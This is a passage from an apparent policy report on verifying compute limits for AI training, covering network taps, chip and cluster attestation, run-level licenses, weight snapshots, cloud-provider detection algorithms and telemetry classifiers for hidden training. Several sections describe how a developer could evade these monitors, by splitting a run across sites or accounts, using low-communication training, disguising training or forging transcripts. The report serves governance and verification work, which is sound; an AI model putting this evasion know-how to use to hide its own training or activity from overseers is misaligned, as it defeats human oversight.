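Giving a regulator all of this traffic would expose users' conversations and companies' models. In the main designs, the tap therefore keeps a hash of each message, which is a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. The same message always produces the same hash, but nobody can recover the message from its hash. In the system that nacicankaya describes, the operator first declares what its computers are doing. The taps then record the time and hash of everything that passes, and sign the record. The operator keeps the messages, and the auditor can later ask for any of them.

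*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies this to all the data entering and leaving a data center. The operator would send the requested messages to a separate facility that checks them without revealing them to the auditor. Its design for the gateway to the outside world combines passive taps, which only copy the data, with active ones, which receive it and send it on.

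Suppose a company declares that a building only serves a chatbot. An auditor picks one minute from the previous month, and the company supplies the prompts and answers from that minute. The facility checks that they match the recorded hashes, then runs the declared model on the same prompts to see whether it gives the same answers. If the chips had sent a training update to another building during that minute, the record would contain hashes that match none of the supplied prompts or answers.

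Taps at the edge of a data center could, in principle, also expose a run that stays inside it. The developer has to send in instructions and data and get the trained model out, and nacicankaya argues that all of this must cross the edge. The auditor would need to confirm that the declared work accounts for the chips' time, because a hidden run could otherwise use the unexplained hours. Someone could also hide information in the timing or formatting of permitted messages. An active tap can remove some of these channels by rewriting or delaying the traffic.

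The defenses can tolerate small leaks through the hidden channels. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from MIRI, where Rahman works, argues that leaks of a few kilobits per second are useless for training in which replicas stay in step. At ten kilobits per second, the 16 GB update from the July prototype would take 148 days to send. Accepting small leaks makes the physical defenses much cheaper, and a bandwidth cap needs the same defenses.

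### Amodo's hashing tests

Tapping a busy link produces a lot of data to process. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* tested whether available hardware could keep up with 400 gigabits per second, a common speed between racks. That is 50 GB per second, which networks divide into packets of between 64 and about 9,000 bytes. If every packet were the smallest size, 595 million would arrive each second.

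At that rate, short hashes are unreliable. By the formula Amodo used, two packets would share a 64-bit hash after about nine seconds on average, and an auditor could not be sure which of them had passed. With a 128-bit hash, the average time would be more than a thousand years.

A server with a 32-core processor kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, using either of two hashing methods. No method kept up with the smallest packets. Amodo had hoped that DPUs would be a cheaper solution, but an Nvidia model with built-in encryption hardware reached only about 162 gigabits per second, and its ordinary processor cores also fell short of 400 gigabits per second.

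Amodo concluded that hashing at full speed is possible but would take bulky equipment, since every link would need its own server and a large cluster can have more than 10,000 links. Amodo expects some systems to need custom hardware, such as field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that engineers can rewire for one task, but it has not yet built that version. nacicankaya is more optimistic because stock-trading networks already use FPGA taps, and says these devices can handle 800 gigabits per second or more.

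Tapping links is much easier at the edge of the data center than inside it. The 600 gigabits per second that nacicankaya estimates for a site with 200,000 chips would fill only one and a half of the links Amodo tested. Taps at the edge would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data center, compared with roughly 0.2% to 1.5% for taps on the links inside. For a $10 billion site, that is under $1 million at the edge and roughly $20 million to $150 million inside.

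Storing traffic from inside the building is also a problem, because one fully used link carries about 4.3 million GB a day, and the operator would have to keep the original data, or enough information to recreate it, in case the auditor asked for it. nacicankaya therefore recommends recording random samples of internal traffic. That should be enough to find a conventional training run, which exchanges gradients thousands of times. A low-communication run exchanges them far less often, so random samples have fewer chances to detect it.

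### What caps and taps prove

A cap shows that a node could not have exchanged data fast enough for certain kinds of training, while a tap lets an auditor test whether the operator has described its work truthfully. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes uses for taps beyond separating training from inference, such as confirming that a data center runs only approved models. Its proposed system could also link each pass through a model to the hardware that ran it and the time it ran.

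| | Fixed Set | Bandwidth cap | Network taps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can prove | Chips in different groups had no fast links | A node could not send more than the cap allows | Sampled traffic matches the declared work |
| Main weakness | Low-communication training over slow links | Low-communication and reinforcement learning | Traffic that avoids the taps or hides in permitted messages |
| What it reveals | Which chips form a group | Amounts of traffic | Hashes, and sampled content inside a trusted facility |
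| Likely cost | New chip designs | Small for the equipment, more for physical security | Under 0.01% of the site at the edge, 0.2–1.5% inside, plus checking |
| Existing chips | No | Yes | Yes on fiber; copper links need new components |

The table's cost for taps leaves out the hardest part, which is for an auditor to rerun the work. Lucid notes that AI chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so developers might have to change their software before an auditor could compare answers. The auditor would also need spare chips and a facility that both sides trusted with the model's weights. A cap requires none of this, and Lucid presents its design as a first stage that a country could deploy while engineers work on taps.

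How much proof a regulator needs depends on the rule. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that checking only broad totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the share of chips used for training, would not stop a state from developing AI in secret. But a domestic compute threshold only limits a broad total, so caps could be enough for sites that only serve users. They are less useful at sites with permission to train, because once the regulator has switched on the fast links for an approved run, it can no longer tell from the cap how many chips joined the run or when the run should have stopped.

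## Attesting a cluster and licensing the run

At sites with permission to train, the chips could provide evidence that a bandwidth cap cannot. Recent data-center chips can produce signed statements about their own condition, which an owner cannot easily forge. The same method could be extended to the connections between chips.

### From one chip to a cluster

Remote attestation lets a verifier check from a distance that a device is genuine and runs approved software. Nvidia builds a private signing key into each chip during manufacturing and never exposes it to software or to the host computer, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip measures its firmware and settings, adds the random number and signs the result. The verifier confirms that the signature comes from a chip Nvidia made, that the measurements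 match published reference values, and that the random number is the one it sent, which rules out a replay of an old response.

Cluster attestation would add four items to this signed statement: the period covered, the chips this chip exchanged data with, the job it worked on, and the number of operations it did. Suppose four chips submit these statements for one day, with operations counted in arbitrary units.

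| Chip | Exchanged data with | Job | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 17 | 3 |
| B | A, C | 17 | 3 |
| C | B | 17 | 3 |
| D | nobody | 22 | 3 |

The verifier first checks that partners list each other. A and B list each other, so the verifier links them, and it links B and C for the same reason. It then adds up the work done by each connected group. A, B and C did nine units of work together, and D did three alone.

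If the owner withheld C's statement, B's would still list C, and the verifier would know that a chip was missing. To hide one chip, the owner would have to withhold the statements of every chip connected to it, directly or through others. This partly solves the problem O'Gara and colleagues raised, that a developer can report only some of the devices in a run. An owner could still withhold the statements of a whole group, unless the chips also needed licenses, because the regulator could then refuse to renew the license of any chip without a statement.

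The lines between chips must represent data the chips exchanged, not cables, because cables also connect chips working on unrelated jobs. The owner chooses the job labels, so they can't replace the lines either. If two chips exchange gigabytes every few seconds under different labels, the regulator should count them as part of one run until the owner explains why they are not.

### What current products can attest

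Nvidia already sells a small version of this. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a chip's attestation result gives its model and identity, its driver and firmware versions, and whether secure startup and debugging are on. The newest format can also list the chip's connections to the switches inside its server. According to Nvidia's *nvSwitch Claims*, a switch's attestation result can list its connections to the chips, so a verifier with both lists can check that they agree. Both lists are optional, and neither format has a field for the job or the number of operations.

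Nvidia provides a program that does the whole check for servers with eight H100s. According to Nvidia's *Architecture*, the program first counts the chips and switches and confirms that each is in the right security mode. It then collects and verifies signed evidence from the chips, followed by the switches. Finally, it compares the connections with the expected layout and marks the chips as ready for use. In the sample output in Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, eight chips and four switches pass every stage.

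Nvidia developed these checks for confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data and models hidden from whoever runs the machine. One protected environment covers at most eight Hopper or Blackwell chips (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). Intel runs a similar verification service, which also accepts up to eight Nvidia chips per request. The newer Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, now in full production, extends the protected environment to 72 AI chips, 36 ordinary processors and the links between them, according to Nvidia.

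Even 72 chips are a small part of a large run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes pre-training on 6,144 Nvidia chips, which would fill at least 85 racks of 72. The racks exchanged data over Ethernet. A verifier who attested each rack perfectly would have more than 85 correct certificates but no proof that the racks were part of the same run.

The equipment between racks can also sign statements. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers its recent network cards and the switch chip in its newest racks, and several components of its GB200 switch trays sign measurements of their firmware. Attestation shows that a network card is genuine and has the right software, but not which other cards it exchanged data with.

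Nvidia is working on larger units. At a conference in June, its engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) presented a confidential-computing system for several nodes and described the difficulty of attesting dozens of chips, processors and switches as one system. They listed binding separate components as an open problem. Unless the parts of a machine are securely bound together, a verifier may accept valid evidence from a genuine chip that is not in that machine. A regulator who made this mistake would put chips in the wrong group.

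Three other features of the current products limit their use for counting compute. Attestation typically happens once, at startup, so it gives no information about the next 100 days. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Nvidia disables the performance counters in full confidential mode, because someone could use them to infer what a customer's program is doing. A regulator would need a separate, protected counter that released only coarse data, such as a daily total. Nvidia also does not promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks. A customer of a reputable cloud company may accept that, but a regulator is checking the server's owner, who can open it at any time.

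Many rented chips offer the customer no attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes a substitute that needs no key from the manufacturer. A program measures how long each part of the chip takes to reach different regions of memory, and the pattern of delays serves as the chip's fingerprint. Together with network measurements, this lets a customer check that a rented chip is the same one as before, of the advertised type and in roughly the advertised place. A regulator could use such fingerprints to avoid counting a chip twice, but they do not show which other chips it is working with.

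Confidential mode lowered output per chip by only 1% to 7.5% in Nvidia's tests of a large language model answering requests. Those tests did not include training, where chips spend more of their time exchanging data.

### Five sites, one run or five

Suppose a developer has five sites with 8,000 H100s each and trains for 100 days. At the rate used throughout, each site does

8,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

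and all five do about 1.4 × 10^26. Every site is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so splitting the run would not avoid the EU's rules. Each is also well below California's 10^26, while the total is above it.

First, suppose the sites exchange updates over attested links. The network equipment at each end signs a record of its partner, and the verifier uses these records to connect the sites in a graph. This puts all 40,000 chips in one group with a total of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Low-communication training doesn't change this result, because a single attested exchange joins two sites in the graph, whether the replicas merge every ten seconds or once a day.

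If the updates travel over the ordinary internet instead, each site's graph ends at the site's own edge, and the verifier finds five separate groups of 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The signatures and counts are all correct, but the regulator doesn't see that the groups form a single run of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Splitting the run would make it less efficient. Epoch AI's estimate for eight nodes suggests that a run on five loses about a quarter of its effective compute, which leaves the equivalent of roughly 10^26 FLOP in a single cluster.

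The regulator could require statements about data that leaves the attested group, even where nobody can identify the recipient. If five sites each sent out similarly large amounts of data at similar intervals, the regulator would have reason to ask why. But large runs also send data outside the group for legitimate reasons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a model trained using sandboxes, which are isolated computers where it could safely run programs. These sandboxes were spread over more than 20 clusters, two cloud companies and four regions. The regulator would need the network taps described earlier or the developer's own account of the run to distinguish such traffic from an exchange of updates.

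### Giving the budget to the run

Petrie's license covers a single chip, whereas a run-level license would cover a declared training run, and all the chips in the run would draw on the same budget. Before starting, the developer would tell the regulator which chips it planned to use and how many operations the run would need. The regulator would open an account for the run and write the account number into each chip's license. Each time a chip's license was renewed, the regulator would subtract the chip's metered use from the account. Chips that serve customers or run simulations would also need accounts, so that every chip-hour counted against exactly one account.

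The five sites would use 96 million chip-hours in 100 days. If the developer declared them as a single run, the account would reach 10^26 FLOP after about 72 days, and the regulator could refuse further renewals until it had approved a larger total. If each license lasted six days, the chips could do up to 8 × 10^24 FLOP more after the regulator refused renewals, so it would have to refuse them slightly before the account reached 10^26 FLOP.

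Petrie's meter counts clock cycles. If the regulator assumed the chip ran at peak speed during every cycle, the same account would reach 10^26 operations after only 29 days. The two sides would have to agree in advance on a realistic number of operations per cycle or use a meter that counts operations.

A run's chips also change over time. The Beam developers resized the group of training chips, using five different arrangements without losing the state of the model. Their pre-training lasted 21.9 days, and a period of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips lasted about four weeks:

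pre-training: 6,144 × 21.9 ≈ 135,000 chip-days
reinforcement learning: 10,500 × 28 ≈ 294,000 chip-days

A tally that stopped at the end of pre-training would have missed about two-thirds of these chip-days. During reinforcement learning, the run used between 3.9 and 5.4 inference chips for every training chip. A run-level license therefore has to cover every stage of the model's training and include the chips used only for inference.

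The scheme needs no new cryptography, because a run number is one more entry in Petrie's signed file. It depends on the protected meter, though, which is still a proposal. It would also disclose more than a per-chip budget does, because the regulator would learn how a company divides its chips among projects and when a large run begins.

Its weakness is that the developer decides what to declare. A developer who registers the five sites as five runs gets five accounts, none of which comes near 10^26. The regulator still gets five specific statements that it can test. If it later finds that the sites merged their models, the developer cannot claim that it was never asked.

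### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the testing of such statements into two tasks. A verifier has to confirm that the declared computing is what the developer says it is, and that there is no undeclared computing in known data centers or on hidden chips. The paper covers uses of thousands of chips for several months, which includes each of the five sites.

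One proposal for known data centers is to compare the declared work with an estimate, from power meters and similar sensors, of how much computing the chips did. Suppose the operator of one of the five sites declares a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and a chatbot service that used 0.8 × 10^25, but the site's electricity use shows that the chips worked at the normal rate for all 100 days. The declared jobs add up to 2.0 × 10^25, and the chips could have done 2.8 × 10^25. The missing 0.8 × 10^25 is almost enough for a separate run at the EU's threshold.

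The comparison depends on knowing how efficiently each job could have run. A developer who says a job wasted half its time can account for twice as many chip-hours, so the verifier needs its own estimate of the best achievable efficiency. Baker and colleagues list making this estimate as an open research problem, along with designing suitable sensors. They say inspectors could add the sensors to existing data centers, unlike features that have to be built into the chips.

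Even perfect accounting would not solve the five-site case. Each site declares a training run that did take place and used all of the site's chip-hours. The accounts therefore balance, but the developer has not declared that the runs are connected, so the verifier has to look at the models.

### Shavit's snapshots

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model, proposes that a chip's firmware pause the chip's work at random moments and copy the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage. The firmware would also hash the copy and either keep the hash on the chip or send it to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in other weights just before each snapshot.

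The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, containing the settings, the training data in the order they were used, and copies of the model saved at intervals. Inspectors would choose chips at random, read their hashes and ask for the matching transcripts. They need the transcript to tell how long a run was, because a snapshot usually contains only a fragment of a model. The developer therefore has to keep transcripts of small runs as well as large ones.

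To test a transcript, the verifier would pick pairs of consecutive saved models and repeat the training between them. If the result is close to the second saved model, that part of the transcript is probably genuine. The result cannot match exactly because small hardware differences build up. The test would run on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so the verifier would learn whether the run obeyed the rules without seeing the data or the weights.

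Few inspections are needed to find a large run. Assume that 40,000 of an owner's 100,000 chips serve the run and that each chip makes a snapshot every ten days on average, the rate in Shavit's calculations. The chance that a randomly chosen chip belongs to the run and has made at least one snapshot in the past 30 days is

0.4 × (1 − e^(−3)) ≈ 0.38.

Five inspections find at least one such chip with a probability of 1 − 0.62^5, or about 91%. That is 60 inspections a year, the number Shavit gives for a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP on a stock of 100,000 chips. Smaller runs are much harder to find, and a run of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP requires nearly 3,000 inspections a year.

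Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor the world for training runs of 10^25 FLOP. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 of them, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The assumed stock is about twice Epoch AI's worldwide count for the end of 2025, so the estimate is not yet out of date.

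Inspectors would also examine the chips for damage. An owner with unlimited physical access can defeat attestation, but Shavit expects most such attacks to leave marks an inspector could find, especially if the manufacturer adds packaging that shows tampering. A developer would then risk discovery even if its forged signatures were perfect.

The hardest part is proving that a transcript is genuine. Existing tests rely on rules of thumb, and researchers have found ways to fool the early ones. Shavit suggests that the developer commit to its settings and data before training begins, which would make it harder to invent a different history afterward. This approach does not work well for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training data during training.

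The design addresses sequential structuring, in which each job continues from the previous job's weights. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate from a short number. But developers often have good reasons to continue from an existing model, so a workable rule would have to let them name the earlier run and add its operations to the new run's total.

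Some chips would have to be exempt from the snapshots, because AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit found no simple way for firmware to tell these from training. Limiting the connections between exempt chips would make them less useful for large runs. Shavit left open how a verifier could confirm those connections later, and cluster attestation could provide a way to do so.

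### Whether snapshots would expose replicas

Shavit's tests establish what happened in one run. Snapshots might also show whether five declared runs are replicas of one model, but the following discussion of that possibility is an untested inference from how the methods work.

In conventional training, replicas hold identical weights after every step. Two chips that hold the same part of the model in different replicas would therefore produce the same hash if they made snapshots during the same step. With 40,000 chips, ten-second steps and a snapshot per chip every ten days, there are 4,000 snapshots a day spread over 8,640 steps, or 0.46 per step. The average number of pairs in the same step is then 0.46²/2 ≈ 0.107. If each replica occupies 64 chips, one pair in 64 will cover the same part of the model:

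0.107 / 64 × 8,640 ≈ 14 matches a day.

That would be plenty of evidence if all 40,000 chips sent their hashes to a central server, but if inspectors read the hashes of only five chips a month, they would almost never find a match.

Low-communication training removes most of the matches between sites. If the five sites merge their models every 500 steps, their weights are identical only just after a merge. There would be 1,728 merges in 100 days, and four-fifths of all pairs would involve different sites, so the verifier could expect

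1,728 × 0.107 × 0.8 / 64 ≈ 2 matches

in the whole run. Even this number is optimistic, because it assumes that every chip stores its part of the model in the same layout. Many training programs also divide the weights among replicas to save memory, which leaves fewer identical parts to compare.

Comparing the weights themselves would work better than comparing hashes. A hash changes completely if a single weight changes, so it cannot show that two models are similar. The owner has stored the full snapshots, so the trusted cluster could measure how far apart their weights are. Replicas that merged an hour ago should be much closer together than models from unrelated runs.

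Similar weights can still have an innocent explanation. Two companies may have started from the same public model, and thousands of chips serving the same chatbot hold identical weights. How the weights change over time is more informative. Models that only share a starting point tend to diverge as they train, whereas replicas diverge and then converge again at every merge.

The transcript may be the best place to look for a connection between the sites. Suppose the verifier repeats a stretch of one site's training that includes a merge. The site's own data can reproduce its weights up to the merge, but not the jump at the merge toward the average of all five replicas. The developer must then either supply the other sites' updates, which reveals the connection, or give a false explanation that passes the test. If the saved models are at least 500 steps apart, every stretch contains a merge,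 so a single check could be enough. This makes the snapshots more useful against parallel structuring than they would be for hash matching alone, but only if the tests for forged transcripts become reliable.

### Workload certificates and FlexHEG

Shavit's scheme checks a small sample of chips after the fact, whereas workload certificates would provide evidence about every declared job. In the on-chip version that Baker and colleagues describe, secure startup ensures that a chip runs approved system software, which records traces of the chip's activity for confidential analysis. A certificate could then tie a trained model to the code, data and hardware that produced it. This would help enforce a compute limit by providing a signed link from each model to the operations that went into it.

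Secure startup and confidential computing are already common, but attestation still needs a reliable way to work out, from inside the system software, which code a chip is running and where its model and data are, even if the developer has tried to obscure them. Baker and colleagues believe this approach could eventually have the smallest margin of error of the six they examined. They also warn that countries may not trust chips made by a rival, and that owners may have to replace insecure ones. If a run were spread across five sites, each with a genuine certificate, the certificates would not show that it was a single run unless each had to list the updates that came from outside its site.

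Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would place a secure processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that resists tampering or reveals it. The processor would monitor data entering and leaving the chip and apply rules that the parties could inspect and later update. Baker and colleagues group FlexHEG with network taps because both intercept data between chips and compare it with the declared work. The strongest versions would need new hardware around the chip.

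FlexHEG could also intervene during a run, whereas the other schemes mostly produce evidence. In the five-site case, a rule might allow a training chip to send updates only to chips with the same run number. The secure processors would send that number with the data, and an exchange between sites would either add the sites' totals or fail. The processors would still have to distinguish model updates from other permitted data, which is also the main difficulty for taps at the edge of a data center.

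| | Available now | Still to be developed | What the verifier learns | What a false declaration could hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster attestation | Checks of chips and switches within a server | Signed partners, jobs and counts across racks and sites | Chip identities, connections and totals | Exchanges over unattested networks |
| Run-level license | Chip identities and signed files | Protected meters and run accounts | Which chips serve which run | One run registered as several |
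| Shavit's snapshots | Signed firmware | Snapshot firmware and reliable transcript tests | Hashes, and test results from a trusted cluster | Work on exempt chips, or a convincing false transcript |
| Workload certificates | Secure startup and confidential computing | Proof of the code, model and data in use | Certified facts about a job, not its contents | Links between separately certified jobs |
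| FlexHEG | Secure processors for other purposes | The combined device and its rules | Whether the chips followed the agreed rules | Updates presented as permitted data |

Baker and colleagues expect that determined states will be able to get around the on-chip and off-chip methods until research advances substantially. They also warn that if a method can stop chips as well as monitor them, whoever controls it could use it against a competitor or political opponent. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

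## Identifying one run rented from several cloud providers

Cluster attestation and protected meters are years from routine use, but a regulator could already use the records cloud companies keep of who rents their chips. These records work well when a developer rents everything from one company, but much less well when it rents from several.

Suppose a developer opens accounts at six providers and trains one replica at each. Every account uses about 5,800 H100s for 100 days and does 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The run-level total is

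6 × 2 × 10^25 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP,

which is above California's threshold, yet no provider sees more than a sixth of it. The split isn't free. If Epoch AI's estimate for eight clusters carries over, the developer loses about 30% of the compute's value.

### What one provider sees

Before a job starts, the customer tells the provider how many servers it needs, with which chips and for how long. From this the provider can calculate chip-hours, which set an upper limit on the job's FLOP. While the job runs, monitoring equipment records how fast data moves between servers, how much data enters and leaves the cluster, and how much power the machines draw. Seferis and Fist say that providers already collect all of this, and that some also record how busy each chip and its memory are.

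Providers don't normally collect customers' code, training data or settings, because that would violate their privacy. Evidence signed by the hardware could supply some facts about these, but Seferis and Fist repeat an estimate that building the technology into chips and servers would take two to four years.

The provider also knows the customer's name, billing address and payment card, which internet addresses and devices log in, and when. It can use these records to add up the customer's work across its own buildings, which *Governing Through the Cloud* calls relatively straightforward. In the six-account example, though, each provider would correctly report one large customer whose work is well below 10^26 FLOP.

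### Classifying jobs and adding them up

Seferis and Fist propose two algorithms for finding such a run. The first classifies a single job. If the customer declares that the job is training, the provider accepts that. Otherwise, it compares three numbers with fixed limits:

total compute ≥ C
speed (total compute divided by duration) ≥ R
bandwidth between servers ≥ B

A job counts as "training" if it reaches all three limits, "potentially training" if it reaches one or two, and "non-training" if it reaches none. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the compute limit, C, at 10^24 FLOP, because a large run may consist of many smaller jobs. The compute figure is what the chips could do at full speed, so a customer who reserves 116 H100s for 100 days reaches C whether the chips are busy or idle.

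Seferis and Fist argue that a developer cannot easily escape this test by disguising a training job as something else, because adding fake activity does not remove the computing that the training needs. The argument is strong for compute and speed but weaker for bandwidth, which low-communication training reduces. However, a job has to reach only one of the limits to attract attention.

The second algorithm takes all of one customer's jobs, leaves out those in the "non-training" class, and repeats these steps for every period in the records:

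1. Add up jobs that ran one after another, and compare the sum with the legal threshold and the average speed with R.
2. Find jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, D, and test their combined compute in the same way.
3. Combine the sequential and parallel jobs and test the result again.

If any combination reaches either limit, the provider marks the customer for inspection.

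The first step deals with sequential structuring, in which each job continues from the last one's weights, but it doesn't check whether the weights were passed on. A company that keeps 2,300 H100s busy for three and a half years reaches 10^26 FLOP even if it trains dozens of unrelated models, so an inspector would have to find out whether any job started from an earlier job's weights.

Taken literally, the algorithm also checks every possible combination of jobs, about a trillion for 40 jobs, so a provider would need a shortcut. Finding the largest total among jobs that don't overlap in time is a standard scheduling calculation. The provider would find the groups of parallel jobs by following chains of data exchange, as with flow records inside a data center.

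If all six accounts belong to one known customer and exchange more than D, the second step adds up their compute and gets 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. But the algorithm starts from a customer's identity, so if the accounts are in six unrelated names, it runs six times and finds 2 × 10^25 FLOP each time. Each account would still fail the speed test, so the regulator would have six customers to inspect but no evidence that they are connected.

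### How many customers the speed test would catch

Seferis and Fist don't try to make an evasive run impossible. They assume that a developer wants its model within about 18 months, and they consider a delay of three years or more "effectively safe," since better models will have overtaken it by then. They would therefore set R low enough that a run below it needs three to four years. Taking three and a half years, or 1.1 × 10^8 seconds:

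R = 10^26 / (1.1 × 10^8) ≈ 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second.

That is the peak speed of about 900 H100s, or just over three of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks at the 8-bit speed Lucid Computing gives. R would be ten times lower for the EU's threshold of 10^25, equal to the peak speed of 90 H100s, which fit in twelve ordinary servers.

Many honest customers rent that much. A customer fails by reaching either the compute limit or the speed limit, so a job that reaches the speed limit fails however short it is. A drug company that simulates proteins on 1,000 H100s for four hours would fail, although it could have done at most 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/7,000 of the threshold. The 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted for the end of 2025 could form at most about 17,000 groups of 900. The number of customers above R is surely much smaller, because a few companies hold a large share of the chips,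 but it is growing as the total number of chips grows.

Seferis and Fist accept that being cautious will mean extra inspections. They expect few customers to need inspecting, because only a few companies can pay for frontier training. That is true of customers who could finish a frontier run in 100 days, but R is set for a run that takes three and a half years, and far more customers can afford 900 chips than 29,000.

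The provider could remove much of the burden by applying the speed test only after a customer's combined jobs had reached 10^24 FLOP at theoretical speed. The drug company would then pass. An account with 5,800 H100s would reach that amount in two days, so the regulator would lose almost no time against the run in the example. A customer with 1,000 H100s would reach it in twelve days.

The regulator would also need to revise the limits regularly. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. If the regulator lowered R at that pace, an R equivalent to 900 H100s today would fall to the equivalent of 100 in two years.

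### How much data the parts exchange

For parallel jobs, everything depends on D. Seferis and Fist would multiply the size of a frontier model by the expected number of gradient updates, then lower the result by "a few orders of magnitude" for safety. They give no figure, but the 671-billion-weight model used earlier can supply one. Its gradient takes up 1.34 TB, and a 100-day run with ten-second steps has 864,000 updates:

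1.34 TB × 864,000 ≈ 1.2 million TB.

Lowering that a thousandfold gives a D of about 1,200 TB. Two replicas that merged every 500 steps without compression would each send about 2,300 TB over the run, so the algorithm would link them. With the 146-fold compression that Covenant-72B achieved, each would send about 16 TB, and the algorithm would miss the link.

The regulator could lower D to 10 TB, but honest customers move that much too. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens take up nearly 30 TB at two bytes per token, so copying one large dataset between two accounts would exceed that threshold. As with the loading of model weights, the direction and persistence of the traffic help identify a single run more than the total does.

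Seferis and Fist give three reasons to expect detection to work even against low-communication training: the remaining traffic would still be large, it would come at regular intervals, and nobody had shown that the methods worked at frontier scale. They also say that a training job normally exchanges no data with the outside world, so any such traffic would be suspicious. Each of these points has since weakened. The Beam model trained with sandboxes at two cloud companies, so some ordinary runs now include outside traffic. Kryś and colleagues point out that developers can vary the timing of exchanges, so regular intervals are unreliable evidence.

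The doubt about whether the method works at scale rested on experiments with models of 100 million to 1 billion weights, trained on four servers with eight chips each. Charles and colleagues have since reached 10 billion weights, and Covenant-72B reached 72 billion over the public internet. Rahman estimates by simulation that 101 sites, each small enough to avoid registration, could match the compute used to train GPT-4, and that 625 could match that of Meta's Llama 3.1. None of these results comes from a frontier run, and the simulation extrapolates a long way, but regulators can no longer assume the method will fail with larger models.

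Seferis and Fist concede only one failure, which is training whose parts exchange almost nothing. Their example is a mixture-of-experts model whose experts train independently and are combined only at the end. Researchers have tried this with small models. If it worked for frontier models, traffic between accounts would reveal very little, and Seferis and Fist say hardware attestation might then become necessary.

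Kryś and colleagues are more cautious. They think data volumes and internet addresses might reveal a split run, but that this will be difficult unless providers share information. The addresses can also be misleading if the parts of the run exchange updates through commercial cloud storage, as Covenant-72B's contributors did. A provider would then have to record which storage accounts its customers used, and the storage company would have to report who else used them.

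The claim that detection is "likely feasible" therefore depends on fairly demanding conditions. Someone must know that the accounts have one owner or see enough data pass between them, and the providers must pool their records. The run's total compute is then easy to calculate. Conventional training across providers would meet these conditions through its traffic alone, but few developers would do it because it would be very slow.

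### Telling training from other work

The algorithms also depend on a provider being able to recognize training when the customer denies it. The three limits are a crude test for this, since a large chatbot service can reach them as easily as a training run. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether the chips' sensor readings could identify training more accurately.

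One method uses nine readings that recent Nvidia chips report once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and the rate at which data passes between the chip and its host computer. Collecting them does not reveal the customer's code or data or measurably slow the customer's work. An earlier method based on detailed performance counters made programs run at least 13 times slower.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. They then trained a random forest, a program that takes a vote among decision trees (here 400), to separate training from everything else. It was 98.2% accurate overall, recognizing 98.9% of the training samples and wrongly marking 3.1% of the others as training. On chip models it had not learned from, it was at least 99.4% accurate for ordinary jobs.

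Training has a physical signature because it includes a backward pass, which calculates the corrections to the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass that produces an answer, so training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. A developer can train less or spread the energy use over a longer period, but it cannot update the weights without a backward pass.

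In the more important, adversarial test, Rahman and Tajdari designed 20 families of disguised training over five rounds and retrained the classifier after each round. To imitate a regulator facing a new trick, they left one family out of the training data and measured how often the classifier still detected it. The table shows the range of detection rates across families in each round.

| Round | Before retraining | After retraining, on unfamiliar disguises |
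|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, single chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 100% |
| 5, evader knows how the classifier works | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The last row is the hardest case, since the evader had studied the previous classifier's internal workings. Retraining raised the worst detection rate from 6% to only 43%. The results for several chips are more relevant to a large run, and there the classifier caught at least 99.6% of cases for every disguise. Communication between the chips gives it more evidence to use. But these tests used at most eight chips in one server, so they are weak evidence about 5,800 chips at one provider, where a developer has more ways to arrange the work.

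The accuracy figures also describe short samples, usually 30 seconds long, and the average run lasted less than three minutes. A 100-day job contains 288,000 such samples. At a false-positive rate of 3.1%, an honest customer's job would produce nearly 9,000 false alarms, so a provider would have to judge the pattern over days or weeks. That works if the errors are scattered, but if they are concentrated in a few unusual kinds of program, the provider will keep flagging the same honest customers however long it watches.

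As with network logs, the sensor readings are easier to trust when the developer rents the chips, because an owner could falsify them unless the hardware protected them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a renting customer controls only its own programs. But some large customers rent whole machines and install the operating system themselves, so a provider would also need a protected way to read the sensors on those machines.

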